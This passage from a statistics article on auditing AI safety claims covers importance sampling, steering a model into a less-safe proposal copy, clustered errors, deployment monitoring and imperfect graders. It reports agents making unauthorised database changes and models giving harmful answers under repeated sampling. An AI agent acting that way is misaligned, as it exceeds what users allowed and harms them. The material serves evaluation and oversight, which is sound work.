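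The variance is smallest when g(x) is proportional to f(x)√v(x). If the task alone determines the outcome, v(x) is 0 or 1, and the best proposal draws only tasks that end in violations, in proportion to their use. Every draw then has a weight of exactly p, so one draw would be enough to determine p. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing p, but it is still a useful target. A practical proposal should draw violating tasks roughly in proportion to their real use and rarely draw other tasks.

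A bad proposal can make the error bars misleading. Suppose email tasks make up 10% of use and fail 1% of the time, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the average failure rate, but the evaluator thinks they are safe and gives them only one draw in 1,000. Each email task then has a weight of 100. In 500 draws, the chance of seeing even one email violation is about 0.5%. Nearly every run therefore gives a rate that is 0.1 points too low, and the error bars miss the problem because they are computed from the same draws. In the remaining runs, one violation raises the estimate by 20 percentage points, which is enough to make the average over many runs correct.

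### A lower bound that keeps its promise

As with the Wald interval, errors of this kind are mainly a problem for someone certifying a system. But a refutation still needs a guaranteed false-alarm rate, which ordinary error bars around p̂ do not provide.

One solution is for the evaluator to choose a cap b before testing and treat any larger weight as b. Capping can only lower the expected result, so it may hide a breach but cannot create one. The evaluator then uses a random number to count each violation with probability equal to its capped weight divided by b. If the developer's claimed limit p₀ holds, each draw adds to the count with probability at most p₀/b, and the exact binomial test applies with p₀/b as the limit.

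In the half-and-half design, a cap of 0.02 makes every violation count fully, so the limit becomes 0.1%/0.02 = 5%. The test then needs 66 tasks and seven violations. If every task comes from the bank-detail class, each task has a weight of 0.01 and the limit is 10%, which gives the same 32-task test as before.

The betting method from the section on early stopping avoids both the cap and the random number. After each draw, with weight wᵢ = f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), the evaluator multiplies the evidence by

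1 + λ (wᵢ yᵢ − p₀)

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1/p₀, chosen before the draw. The factor is never negative, and its expected value is 1 + λ(p − p₀), which is at most 1 if the claim holds. The evidence is therefore an e-process, and the earlier threshold of 20 applies. With every draw from the bank-detail class and a stake suited to a rate of 27%, a violation multiplies the evidence by 2.7 and a clean task by 0.81, and the test takes about 30 tasks on average.

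The evaluator can also revise the proposal as results come in, provided each weight uses the probabilities in force when the task was drawn. A proposal that leaves out some violating tasks can still be used to show that the system breaks the claimed bound, because missing violations only lower the weighted total. Putting an upper bound on the violation rate is harder because it requires a limit on how large the weights can be. Without that limit, the violations could be concentrated in tasks that the evaluator hardly ever draws.

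### Drawing out a model's rare responses

The same correction works for the randomness in a model's responses to one prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much a test can miss by checking only one response per request. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT when it always chose its most probable next word. When 10,000 responses were randomly sampled for each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

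Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so they built a less safe copy of each model as the proposal distribution. They compared the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added the average difference to its activations as it generated text. The altered model gives harmful answers far more often. Each harmful answer then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

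Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, although 500 ordinary responses would have a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful one. The comparison is weaker for the rarest behaviour, because the plain-sampling estimates came from 10,000 responses and the researchers left out requests for which none of those responses was harmful.

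The weights can become very large in long responses. Mixing the two models' probabilities equally at every token (a word or part of one) keeps the proposal close to the original model, but the weight can still grow by a factor of up to 2 with each token, or up to 2^100 after 100 tokens. If the evaluator instead picks one of the two models with equal probability to write the whole response, and computes the weight from the resulting mixture, the weight never exceeds 2.

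A result for one prompt is weak evidence about a population of prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated chance of failure on one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from about one in a million to 19%. To test a claim about ordinary use, the evaluator should draw a new prompt from that population for each trial and use the altered model only for the response. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so an outside evaluator needs the developer's help to apply it to a closed model.

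### Using cheap predictions

When scoring takes most of the resources, a small model can predict which tasks are worth scoring, a method called active testing. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model a few labelled examples and used it to estimate how badly the model under test would do on each input in an unlabelled pool. They sampled inputs with high predicted loss more often. Their estimator uses weights to correct for this uneven sampling and for sampling without replacement, so it remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

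Across four text-classification datasets and up to 400 labels, the median squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match that error. The saving is far smaller than in the bank-detail example because the estimate was of an average loss, to which many inputs contribute, rather than a rare failure. A 4-billion-parameter model worked well as a guide for testing a 70-billion-parameter model.

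Active testing did badly on one film-review dataset because some labels were wrong. The program chooses inputs before seeing their labels, so its predictions don't allow for labelling errors. Of the 45 examples on which the model under test had the highest loss, 75% had incorrect labels, and the problem disappeared once the researchers removed the 136 examples with the highest loss. In a weighted sample, a scoring error distorts the estimate most when it falls on a task that the evaluator rarely draws, because such tasks have large weights.

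Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error of a single run by resampling its weighted results. They state that this method has no theoretical guarantee, because each draw depends on the ones before it. But in most runs with at least 100 labels, their intervals for the error contained the true value about 94% of the time. The method is useful for checking an estimate, but a refutation should use the betting bound, which allows for such dependence.

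*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with free-text answers. Its method needs no training, and the results come close to those of an ideal Neyman allocation based on the true variances.

Finding more failures doesn't by itself give a better estimate of their rate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling designs on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified reviews as positive or negative. With 200 tests, random sampling found 16 to 23 errors on average, depending on the dataset. A stratified design found 70 to 79 but gave the least accurate estimates of the error rate, while random sampling was often among the most accurate. The model was wrong on 8% to 11% of reviews, so random sampling found enough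 errors to estimate the rate, but it would find too few if the rate were 0.1%.

Predictions can also enter the estimate directly. Suppose a cheap program gives every task x a predicted chance of violation s(x), and its average over a very large pool of real tasks is s̄. The evaluator runs the assistant on n random tasks and computes

p̂ = s̄ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − s(xᵢ))

The second term corrects the program's average error, so the estimate is unbiased even if the program is useless. This is called prediction-powered inference. If the evaluator fixes the program before seeing the outcomes, betting on whether the average of y − s(x) exceeds p₀ − s̄ gives a valid test.

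For rare violations the gain is modest. In the running example, a program that predicted the exact rate for each type of task, 27% for bank-detail tasks and 0.03% for all others, would reduce the variance by only 24%. It still couldn't identify which bank-detail tasks would produce violations, and random sampling would still select very few bank-detail tasks. The evaluator gains much more by using the same predictions to decide which tasks to run.

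### Estimates that go beyond the observed failures

All the tests above count violations observed in tasks or responses drawn with known probabilities. Some methods instead estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in the sample. These methods must make an assumption about the unobserved part of the distribution, and the false-alarm rate α does not include the risk that this assumption is wrong.

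Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up an early benchmark for this problem. They fed strings of randomly drawn tokens to three very small language models and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They used over four billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use at most 65,536 runs.

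Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs likely to produce the token. Another extrapolated from the model's activations. It split each activation into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part, turning n observations into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling did better overall, but they argue that searching for examples can't always work. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

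Their ranking depended on first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, much like the email example above. The extrapolation's estimates were systematically too high, which is the worse error for someone deciding whether to accuse a developer.

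Parulekar and Liu propose a third approach, called splitting, which breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. For a probability of one in a million, the program might keep the tenth of its samples that come closest to producing the token, make varied copies of them, and repeat this six times. Splitting did as well as or better than the earlier extrapolation on measures that treat overestimates and underestimates about equally, but worse on measures that penalise underestimates more heavily. It varies the model's activations rather than the input text, and draws them from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. An activation that yields the token may therefore correspond to no real input, and they trace some of their largest underestimates to a poor fit in the distribution's tails.

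*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses real outputs to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method starts with a completion, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours difficult text. It then combines samples collected with different degrees of this bias to estimate how common each level of difficulty would be without it. With the same number of tokens as plain sampling, about 400 million for each measure, it estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. The method needs only the model's completions, so it could work through an ordinary paid interface.

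The output is real, but the probabilities are approximate. Each completion builds on the previous one, and the chain represents the intended distribution only if it runs long enough. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the tail estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues regard those estimates as probably right to within an order of magnitude. They also warn that reading their intervals as having a definite coverage "requires care". The main results concern one prompt and a readability score that changes gradually. Most violations are all-or-nothing, so there are no intermediate scores to guide the search towards them.

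The most ambitious method extrapolates from a small test to a whole deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt elicits a harmful output, then predict the largest such probability among many more prompts. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. If the largest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the line predicts about 0.2% among 10,000 and 1.7% among 100,000.

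Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse tests. In these tests, Claude models were asked for instructions on making dangerous substances, and the quantity measured was mostly the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Across all the sample sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Even a forecast that the limit would be broken would not refute a developer's claim, because it assumes that the straight line continues and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. Their forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they more often overstated the risk. The forecasts were also of the probability for the single worst prompt, not the average rate.

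Forecasts are better suited to deciding where to spend real trials. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for generating attacks on a fixed budget. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it picked correctly 79% of the time. If an evaluator's suspicion about a class of tasks is this reliable, they can then draw fresh tasks from that class, and as few as 32 may be enough to settle the claim.

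## What happens when trials are not independent?

The binomial tests in the earlier sections assume that one trial's outcome gives no information about another's. Evaluators often break this assumption by running each prompt several times.

Suppose an evaluator draws 30 prompts at random from ordinary use and runs each one ten times. On 1% of all prompts the assistant always takes a prohibited action, and on the rest it never does. Its violation rate is exactly 1%, so the developer's claim is true. The exact test for 300 trials declares the bound broken at seven violations, and a single failing prompt produces ten. The chance of drawing at least one failing prompt is

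1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

so false alarms are about five times as common as the evaluator promised.

### How much a repeated run is worth

In practice a prompt usually fails on some runs and not on others. Let θ be the chance that a given prompt ends in a violation. It varies from prompt to prompt, and its average p is the violation rate. The intra-cluster correlation is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts:

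ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of failing, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) splits the variance of AI agents' scores in the same way, into differences between tasks and inconsistency on a single task.

With n prompts and m runs of each, the total for one prompt has m variance terms of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρp(1 − p). Adding these up over all prompts gives the variance of the observed rate:

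Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. The nm runs carry about as much information as nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. This number is the effective sample size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, uses the same formula for repeated attempts at a task. In the opening example, ρ is 1, so the design effect is 10 and the 300 runs have an effective sample size of 30.

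Running each prompt more times can't make up for having too few prompts, because the effective sample size from one prompt never exceeds 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives k(1 − ρ)/(1 − kρ) as the number of observations needed from a single cluster (here, the runs of one prompt) to match k independent observations. With ρ = 0.212, one prompt is worth at most 4.7 independent trials, and matching four takes 21 runs.

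Turning down the randomness of the model's answers doesn't help either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which brought clustered standard errors into language-model evaluation, gives an example with true/false questions whose chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With randomness switched off, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples. The evaluator is also then testing a different system from the one in use.

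### Correlations in real evaluations

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how consistently AI agents do damage. Its test suite, AgentRelBench, has 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support systems. In one task, the agent should reopen an incident but refuse to advance a change request that lacks a board's approval. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the database, and a program compares the database before and after to find changes the task did not authorise. Nine models made 2,128 runs in total, usually eight or 16 per model on each task.

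No model caused damage on every run of any task. The highest rate was 12 of 16. Claude Opus 4.6 made unauthorised changes in 5 of 32 runs of the change-request task, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and about 18 runs would be needed to bring that chance below 5%. Among the 13 harmful pairs of model and task in the development set, a single run misses the damage 80% of the time on average. For the five harmful pairs in the held-out set, which Khurdi kept separate from the task design, the figure is 57.5%. Khurdi had required at least eight pairs for a confirmatory result, so he reports this figure only as descriptive.

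These miss rates are probably too low, because a pair counts as harmful only if it caused damage in Khurdi's runs, which leaves out many pairs that rarely cause damage. No task always failed, perhaps partly because Khurdi planned the suite so that most tasks would cause damage some of the time.

Across 100 pairs of model and task, the correlation between runs was 0.212. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) found a similar value when measuring how often AI systems with web search name an individual estate agent, car seller or insurance broker. It collected 2,400 answers by running 120 prompts 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the full set was worth about 407 independent answers. In one comparison, English prompts produced a name more than twice as often as their translations. The p-value was 0.0000073 when the answers were treated as independent, and 0.074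 after correcting for the repeated prompts. Żatuchin works for a company in this market, but the correction weakened one of the study's own results.

The table adds two measurements. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies errors in a memory that an AI agent writes for itself. The correlation was small, but it still raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164. Miller's example is MGSM, a mathematics benchmark that asks each question in ten languages. Grouping the translations of each question made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28.

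| Study | Groups and repeats | Correlation | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* | 36 facts, 10 runs each | 0.077 | 1.7 |
| Khurdi | 100 pairs of model and task, mostly 8 or 16 runs each | 0.212 | 2.5 for 8 runs, 4.2 for 16 |
| Żatuchin | 120 prompts, 20 answers each | 0.258 | 5.9 |
| Miller, on MGSM | 250 questions, 10 languages each | about 0.28 | 3.5 |

An evaluator shouldn't reuse one of these values for a new test. Within Żatuchin's data, the design effect ranged from 2.3 for prompts about Poland to 8.9 for prompts about the Baltic states. The outcomes were also much more common than a violation that occurs in 1% of trials. Żatuchin's models named someone in 26% of answers, and about 4% of the runs behind Khurdi's 0.212 caused damage.

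### When runs are the right unit

Whether repeats count as independent trials depends on what the claim covers. Suppose the developer's claim covers only a published list of 30 prompts. If one of those prompts always fails, the violation rate on the list is 3.3%, and the ten violations in the opening example correctly refute the claim. If every prompt gets the same number of independent runs, the ordinary test for 300 trials keeps its false-alarm rate. The opening example produced a false alarm only because its 30 prompts represented a larger population.

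*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews when researchers need to correct for clusters, citing work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues. On that account, the need depends on how the researcher drew the sample, and correlation within groups isn't enough by itself to require a correction.

Claude 2's model card, discussed in the first section, reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts, with five responses per prompt. If each of the four prompts drew at least one harmful response, between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Suppose the number was 20 and someone wanted to test a limit of 0.5% per response for prompts of this kind. The p-value is below 0.1% if each response counts as a trial, but 8.4% if each prompt does, which is too high to refute the limit.

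### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is never to repeat a prompt. If the evaluator draws 300 prompts independently and runs each once, the outcomes are independent whatever the value of ρ, and the exact test applies. The table compares this with other ways of testing the 1% claim. The last two columns assume that the correlation is 0.212 and that the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

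| Design | Violations needed | False alarms if 1% of prompts always fail | False alarms if ρ = 0.212 | Power at a true rate of 3% if ρ = 0.212 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 prompts, 10 runs each, ordinary test | 7 | 26% | 12% | 65% |
| 30 prompts, 10 runs each, beta-binomial test with ρ = 0.212 | 10 | 26% | 3.7% | 41% |
| 30 prompts, one run each | 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 23% |
| 300 prompts, one run each | 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 80% |

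The beta-binomial test calculates the distribution of the total count from that beta curve. Its guarantee holds if ρ is right, but fails completely if the prompts that fail do so every time. Estimating ρ from the same data is difficult when violations are rare. For the 13 harmful pairs in Khurdi's development set, the estimated variance between pairs was negative, so the program recorded a correlation of zero. Khurdi treats this as a lack of detectable structure, not as proof that there is none. An evaluator who used such a zero as the true value of ρ would be running the ordinary test.

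The way an evaluator groups the data also affects the estimate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a beta-binomial model to language models that judge the same answer repeatedly. It calculates the design effect separately for correct and incorrect answers. An accurate judge accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones, and pooling the two groups would make this difference look like correlation.

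Miller's clustered standard error doesn't need a value for ρ. If s is the score of one run, s̄ the overall average and N the total number of runs, it is approximately

SE = (1/N) √(Σ over prompts of (Σ over runs of (s − s̄))²)

The clustered standard error sums the deviations within each prompt before squaring them. Deviations with the same sign therefore accumulate, and repeated failures on one prompt raise the standard error far more than the same number of failures scattered across prompts. Suppose one of 30 prompts fails on all ten of its runs and the others never fail, so the observed failure rate is 3.3%. The ordinary standard error is 1.0 percentage points, which gives a lower bound of 1.6% and would refute the claim. The clustered standard error is 3.3 points, which puts the lower bound below zero, so the claim is not refuted. Averaging the ten runs of each prompt and treating the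 30 averages as the data gives almost the same result. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage.

A cluster bootstrap reaches a similar result by simulation. The program draws 30 prompts with replacement from the 30 in the sample, keeps all the runs of each, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* prefers the bootstrap to the design-effect formula because it approximates the distribution of the statistic the researcher uses. The program must resample whole prompts; in Żatuchin's study, resampling single responses made the intervals about a third too narrow.

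Both methods need many clusters. Didenko and colleagues report a rule of thumb of about 50, and false-alarm rates of 8% to 12% at a nominal 5% with 11 to 20 clusters. When violations are rare, the number of failing prompts matters more than the total number, and the usual error is to miss a real violation rather than raise a false alarm. If two of 30 prompts always fail, 13% of bootstrap samples contain neither of them, so the 5% lower bound is zero. The exact test on one run per prompt would have refuted the claim with the same two failures. The bootstrap lower bound rises above zero only if a third prompt also fails.

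Repeats make sense when tasks are expensive to build. If a new task costs as much as C runs, the number of runs per task that gives the most precise estimate for the money is about

m = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.212, a task that costs as much as 20 runs is worth running about nine times, but a prompt that comes almost free from usage logs is worth running only once.

### The condition a betting test needs

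An evaluator who repeats tasks can still guarantee a false-alarm rate by betting once per task. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed such bets for any outcome between 0 and 1 in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). The outcome here is the share of a task's runs that end in a violation. With the bet designed for a 3% rate, a task with violations in all ten runs multiplies the evidence by 3, and a task with violations in four of them multiplies it by 1.8. Betting on each run separately would multiply the evidence by 3^10, or 59,049, after a single task with violations in all ten runs.

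The second procedure goes wrong because of what the evaluator already knows before each run. Let q be the chance that the next trial ends in a violation, given all the results so far. For a stake λ fixed before the trial, the expected factor is

1 + λ(q − p₀)

This is at most 1 whenever q is at most the limit p₀, which is enough for the guarantee, as the section on early stopping explained. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) proves this as a lemma without restricting how trials depend on one another. Repeated runs of a prompt break the condition on q, because after one violation the chance of another on the same prompt is p + ρ(1 − p), which is 22% when p is 1% and ρ is 0.212.

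| How the trials arise | Is q within the limit at every trial when the claim is true? |
|---|---|
| A new random prompt each time | Yes |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | No, but betting once per prompt restores it |
| Draws without replacement from a fixed pool | Yes, after adjusting the limit before each draw |
| Runs that change the conditions for later runs | Only if the claim covers every state the system can reach |
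| A system that changes during the test | Only if the claim holds at all times, not just on average |

### Drawing from a finite pool

Trials can be dependent when the claim is about a fixed set of records. Suppose a developer claims that at most 1% of last month's 1,000 logged tasks, or ten tasks, contain a prohibited action, and an evaluator checks the tasks in random order without repeats. Each violation found leaves one fewer among the unchecked tasks, so the chance of finding a violation in the next task depends on the earlier results.

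The dependence follows a simple formula. If the pool has N records and the evaluator has found S violations in the first t, the claim allows the remaining records an average rate of at most

(Np₀ − S)/(N − t)

Suppose a claim allows at most ten violations in 1,000 records, and a test draws the records without replacement. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) uses the highest violation rate the remaining records can have under the claim as the moving limit for a betting test. After 100 records with four violations, the other 900 can contain at most six, so the limit for the next draw falls to 0.67%. After 500 records with no violations, it would be 2%. An eleventh violation disproves the claim with certainty.

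An evaluator with a fixed sample can use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If 300 of the 1,000 records are sampled, six violations are enough to refute the claim with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, while the binomial test would require seven.

These methods treat the outcomes in the pool as fixed. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) states that the order of observation is the only source of randomness. The methods therefore suit recorded outcomes better than prompts on which the assistant might behave differently next time. If the claim is about future use and the 1,000 tasks are only a sample of it, the evaluator should go back to the binomial test.

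### Runs that affect later runs

An assistant that keeps notes between tasks can carry an error forward. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance in each task of writing a bad note, which then makes it break its rules for ten tasks on average before it corrects the note. Its long-run violation rate is about 1%. But in 300 consecutive tasks, it has roughly a 15% chance of seven or more violations, which is three times the permitted false-alarm rate.

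If the developer had claimed that the chance of a violation was at most 1% in any task, *whatever happened before it*, the long run of violations would be evidence against the claim, and a betting test could use every task. To test a claim about the average rate, the evaluator has to separate the runs.

Khurdi did this by loading a new database for every run. To check that the separation worked, Khurdi gave identical commands to five separately loaded copies, which ended up the same in everything except timestamps. The testing software also repeated any run that ended in an error, up to five times, and kept only the last attempt. Khurdi switched these retries off because they would hide violations if violations tend to cause errors.

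If users have an assistant that remembers earlier tasks, an evaluator who resets its memory after every task is measuring a different product. The evaluator can instead run many separate sessions of realistic length and bet once per session on the share of its tasks that end in a violation.

### A system that changes during the test

Developers update hosted models, and users' requests change with the season or the news. If the claim is that the violation rate never exceeds 1%, a betting test stays valid when such changes occur, because q stays at or below 1% as long as the claim is true.

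A claim about the average is harder to test. Suppose the assistant's rate is 0% for the first 150 tasks and 2% for the next 150, so the average never exceeds 1%. An evaluator who bets nothing at first and starts the 3% bet at task 151 has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Keeping the same stake from the first task avoids this problem. If the average rate so far is within the limit, the expected factors so far average at most 1, and because they are positive, their product is also at most 1. However, the evidence then shrinks to about a twentieth of a dollar during the first half, before the violations start.

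Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built a monitoring method around the average over all trials so far, which they call the running risk. They argue that an alarm should respond to a rise in errors and ignore harmless changes in the inputs. Their method compares two numbers:

- an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the original test data, plus a tolerance that the operator chooses
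- a lower confidence bound on the running risk since deployment, valid at all times

The monitor raises an alarm when its lower bound on the system's error rate in deployment exceeds its upper bound on the error rate before deployment. The probability of a false alarm is at most the sum of the probabilities that each bound is wrong. An evaluator with a fixed limit, such as 1%, can use that limit in place of the upper bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which adjusts its stakes to the data, requires the system's error rate to stay constant. For a changing rate they use a different bound, which takes the variance of the data into account and requires only that trials be independent. Real traffic can violate even this requirement. If a customer sends the same failing request 50 times, for example, the monitor should count those requests as one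 trial.

A running average also reacts slowly. If the assistant has handled 10,000 tasks at a rate of 0.5% and its rate then jumps to 3%, the average doesn't reach 1% until 2,500 tasks later. Until then, no valid test of the average can be expected to raise an alarm.

A claim that the rate is within 1% at all times allows much faster detection. The evaluator can divide $1 equally among 200 bets and start a new bet every 100 tasks, much as Zhou and colleagues did in their adaptive audits. The bet that starts just after the jump has to grow 4,000-fold to bring the total to $20 alone, which takes about 630 tasks at a rate of 3%. The false-alarm rate stays at 5% over all 20,000 tasks.

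Many monitoring systems drop that overall guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a full test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of the tests rejects. Such a monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designers control the average time before the first one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to deployed models and shows that the expected delay is shorter when errors increase more. An alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to start a new test on fresh tasks, but it doesn't refute a claim at the 5% level.

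After deployment, most of the effort usually goes into finding out which outputs were wrong. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce this effort with the prediction-powered estimates described in the previous section. At each step, their monitor combines one human label with a second model's predictions for 15 unlabelled inputs.

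In the language-model experiment, a small question-answering model received harder questions from step 200 onwards. The running risk crossed the limit at about step 280. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which uses only the human labels, raised an alarm at about step 530, and the new method raised one at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 making the predictions, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. The predictions removed only part of the delay between the crossing and the alarm, even though the experiments allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 25% by default. At the 5% rate used here, the alarms would have come later.

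## What if the grader makes mistakes?

The tests so far assume that the grader scores every trial correctly. If it doesn't, the evaluator tests the rate at which the grader flags outputs, which may differ a lot from the violation rate.

Suppose the assistant's true violation rate is 0.5%, so the developer's claim of at most 1% is true. The grader is a language model that flags 90% of violations but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. If p is the violation rate, s the share of violations the grader flags (its sensitivity) and f the share of harmless outputs it flags, the flagged rate is

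r = s p + f (1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995 = 1.445%

More than two-thirds of the flags are false, because harmless outputs are much more common than violations. If the evaluator counts every flag as a violation, the exact test rejects this true claim 15% of the time with 300 tasks, 72% with 3,000 and 99% with 10,000. A larger sample makes this error more likely because it gives a more precise estimate of the flag rate, which is above the claimed bound.

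Missed violations make the measured rate too low. If a grader flags only 20% of violations and no harmless outputs, an assistant with a true violation rate of 3% appears to have a rate of 0.6%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge with a similar detection rate, which checked agents that handle customers' transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

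### Correcting the flagged rate

Solving the equation above for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the formula gives (0.01445 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.005, which is the true rate of 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for language-model judges.

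To test a claim, the evaluator can convert the limit instead of the flagged rate, as *Noisy but Valid* does. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% would have a flagged rate of 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.01 = 1.89%, so the claim fails if the flagged rate is above 1.89%. If the evaluator knew s and f exactly, the exact binomial test would apply with this new limit. Detecting a true rate of 3% with 80% power would take about 500 graded tasks, compared with 301 with a perfect grader.

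In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and f from outputs that people have also labelled by hand, called a calibration set. *Noisy but Valid* adds the uncertainty of both estimates to the threshold. Its test is for certifying a system, but with the direction reversed, the evaluator declares the bound broken when the flagged rate exceeds

r₀ + 1.645 √( r₀(1 − r₀)/n + p₀² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p₀)² f(1 − f)/m₀ )

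Here r₀ is the converted limit, n is the number of graded tasks, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of violations and harmless outputs in the calibration set. At a limit of 1%, the last term matters most. Grading more tasks shrinks only the first term, so a large run can't make up for a small calibration set.

*Noisy but Valid* says its false-alarm control holds for finite samples, but its theorem allows an additional error that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes. This error can be large when the limit is low. Suppose an assistant's true failure rate is exactly the 1% limit, and people label 200 of its outputs. There is a 14% chance that the grader wrongly flags none of them. The estimates of f and its uncertainty are then both zero, so the threshold is at most about 1.1%. The real flagged rate is 1.89%, so a long run will wrongly refute the claim. The false-alarm rate is therefore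 nearly three times what the evaluator promised. The paper's limitations section warns that the approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggests Clopper–Pearson bounds as a remedy.

Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by adding one correct and one incorrect judgment to each calibration count, so that no estimated error rate is exactly zero. In 10,000 simulated evaluations per setting, their 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. But this is weak evidence about a 1% limit, because their simulated judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and they tried true rates in steps of five percentage points.

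Other applications show that the correction is fragile when it depends on few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one error rate on a film dataset from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in s and f by drawing new values of them 10,000 times and recalculating the corrected rate each time. Its classifier wrongly flagged three of 94 negative cases, so the formula gives a rate below zero whenever the classifier flags fewer than 3.2% of cases.

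A guarantee is possible with exact bounds, and it doesn't require knowing the sensitivity. Since s is at most 1,

p ≥ (r − f) / (1 − f)

The evaluator needs only a lower confidence bound on r and an upper one on f, each with half of the 5% error. If the grader wrongly flags ten of 1,000 harmless outputs, the upper bound on f is 1.83%, so the evaluator has to show that the flagged rate exceeds 2.81%. If the true violation rate is 3%, this takes more than 3,000 graded tasks as well as the 1,000 hand labels, whereas grading every task by hand would take only 301 tasks.

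The calibration outputs should also come from the system under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by Youden's J, which equals s − f and is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. An evaluator who calibrated that judge on the first model's answers would greatly overestimate how well it grades the second model's.

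### Using hand labels more efficiently

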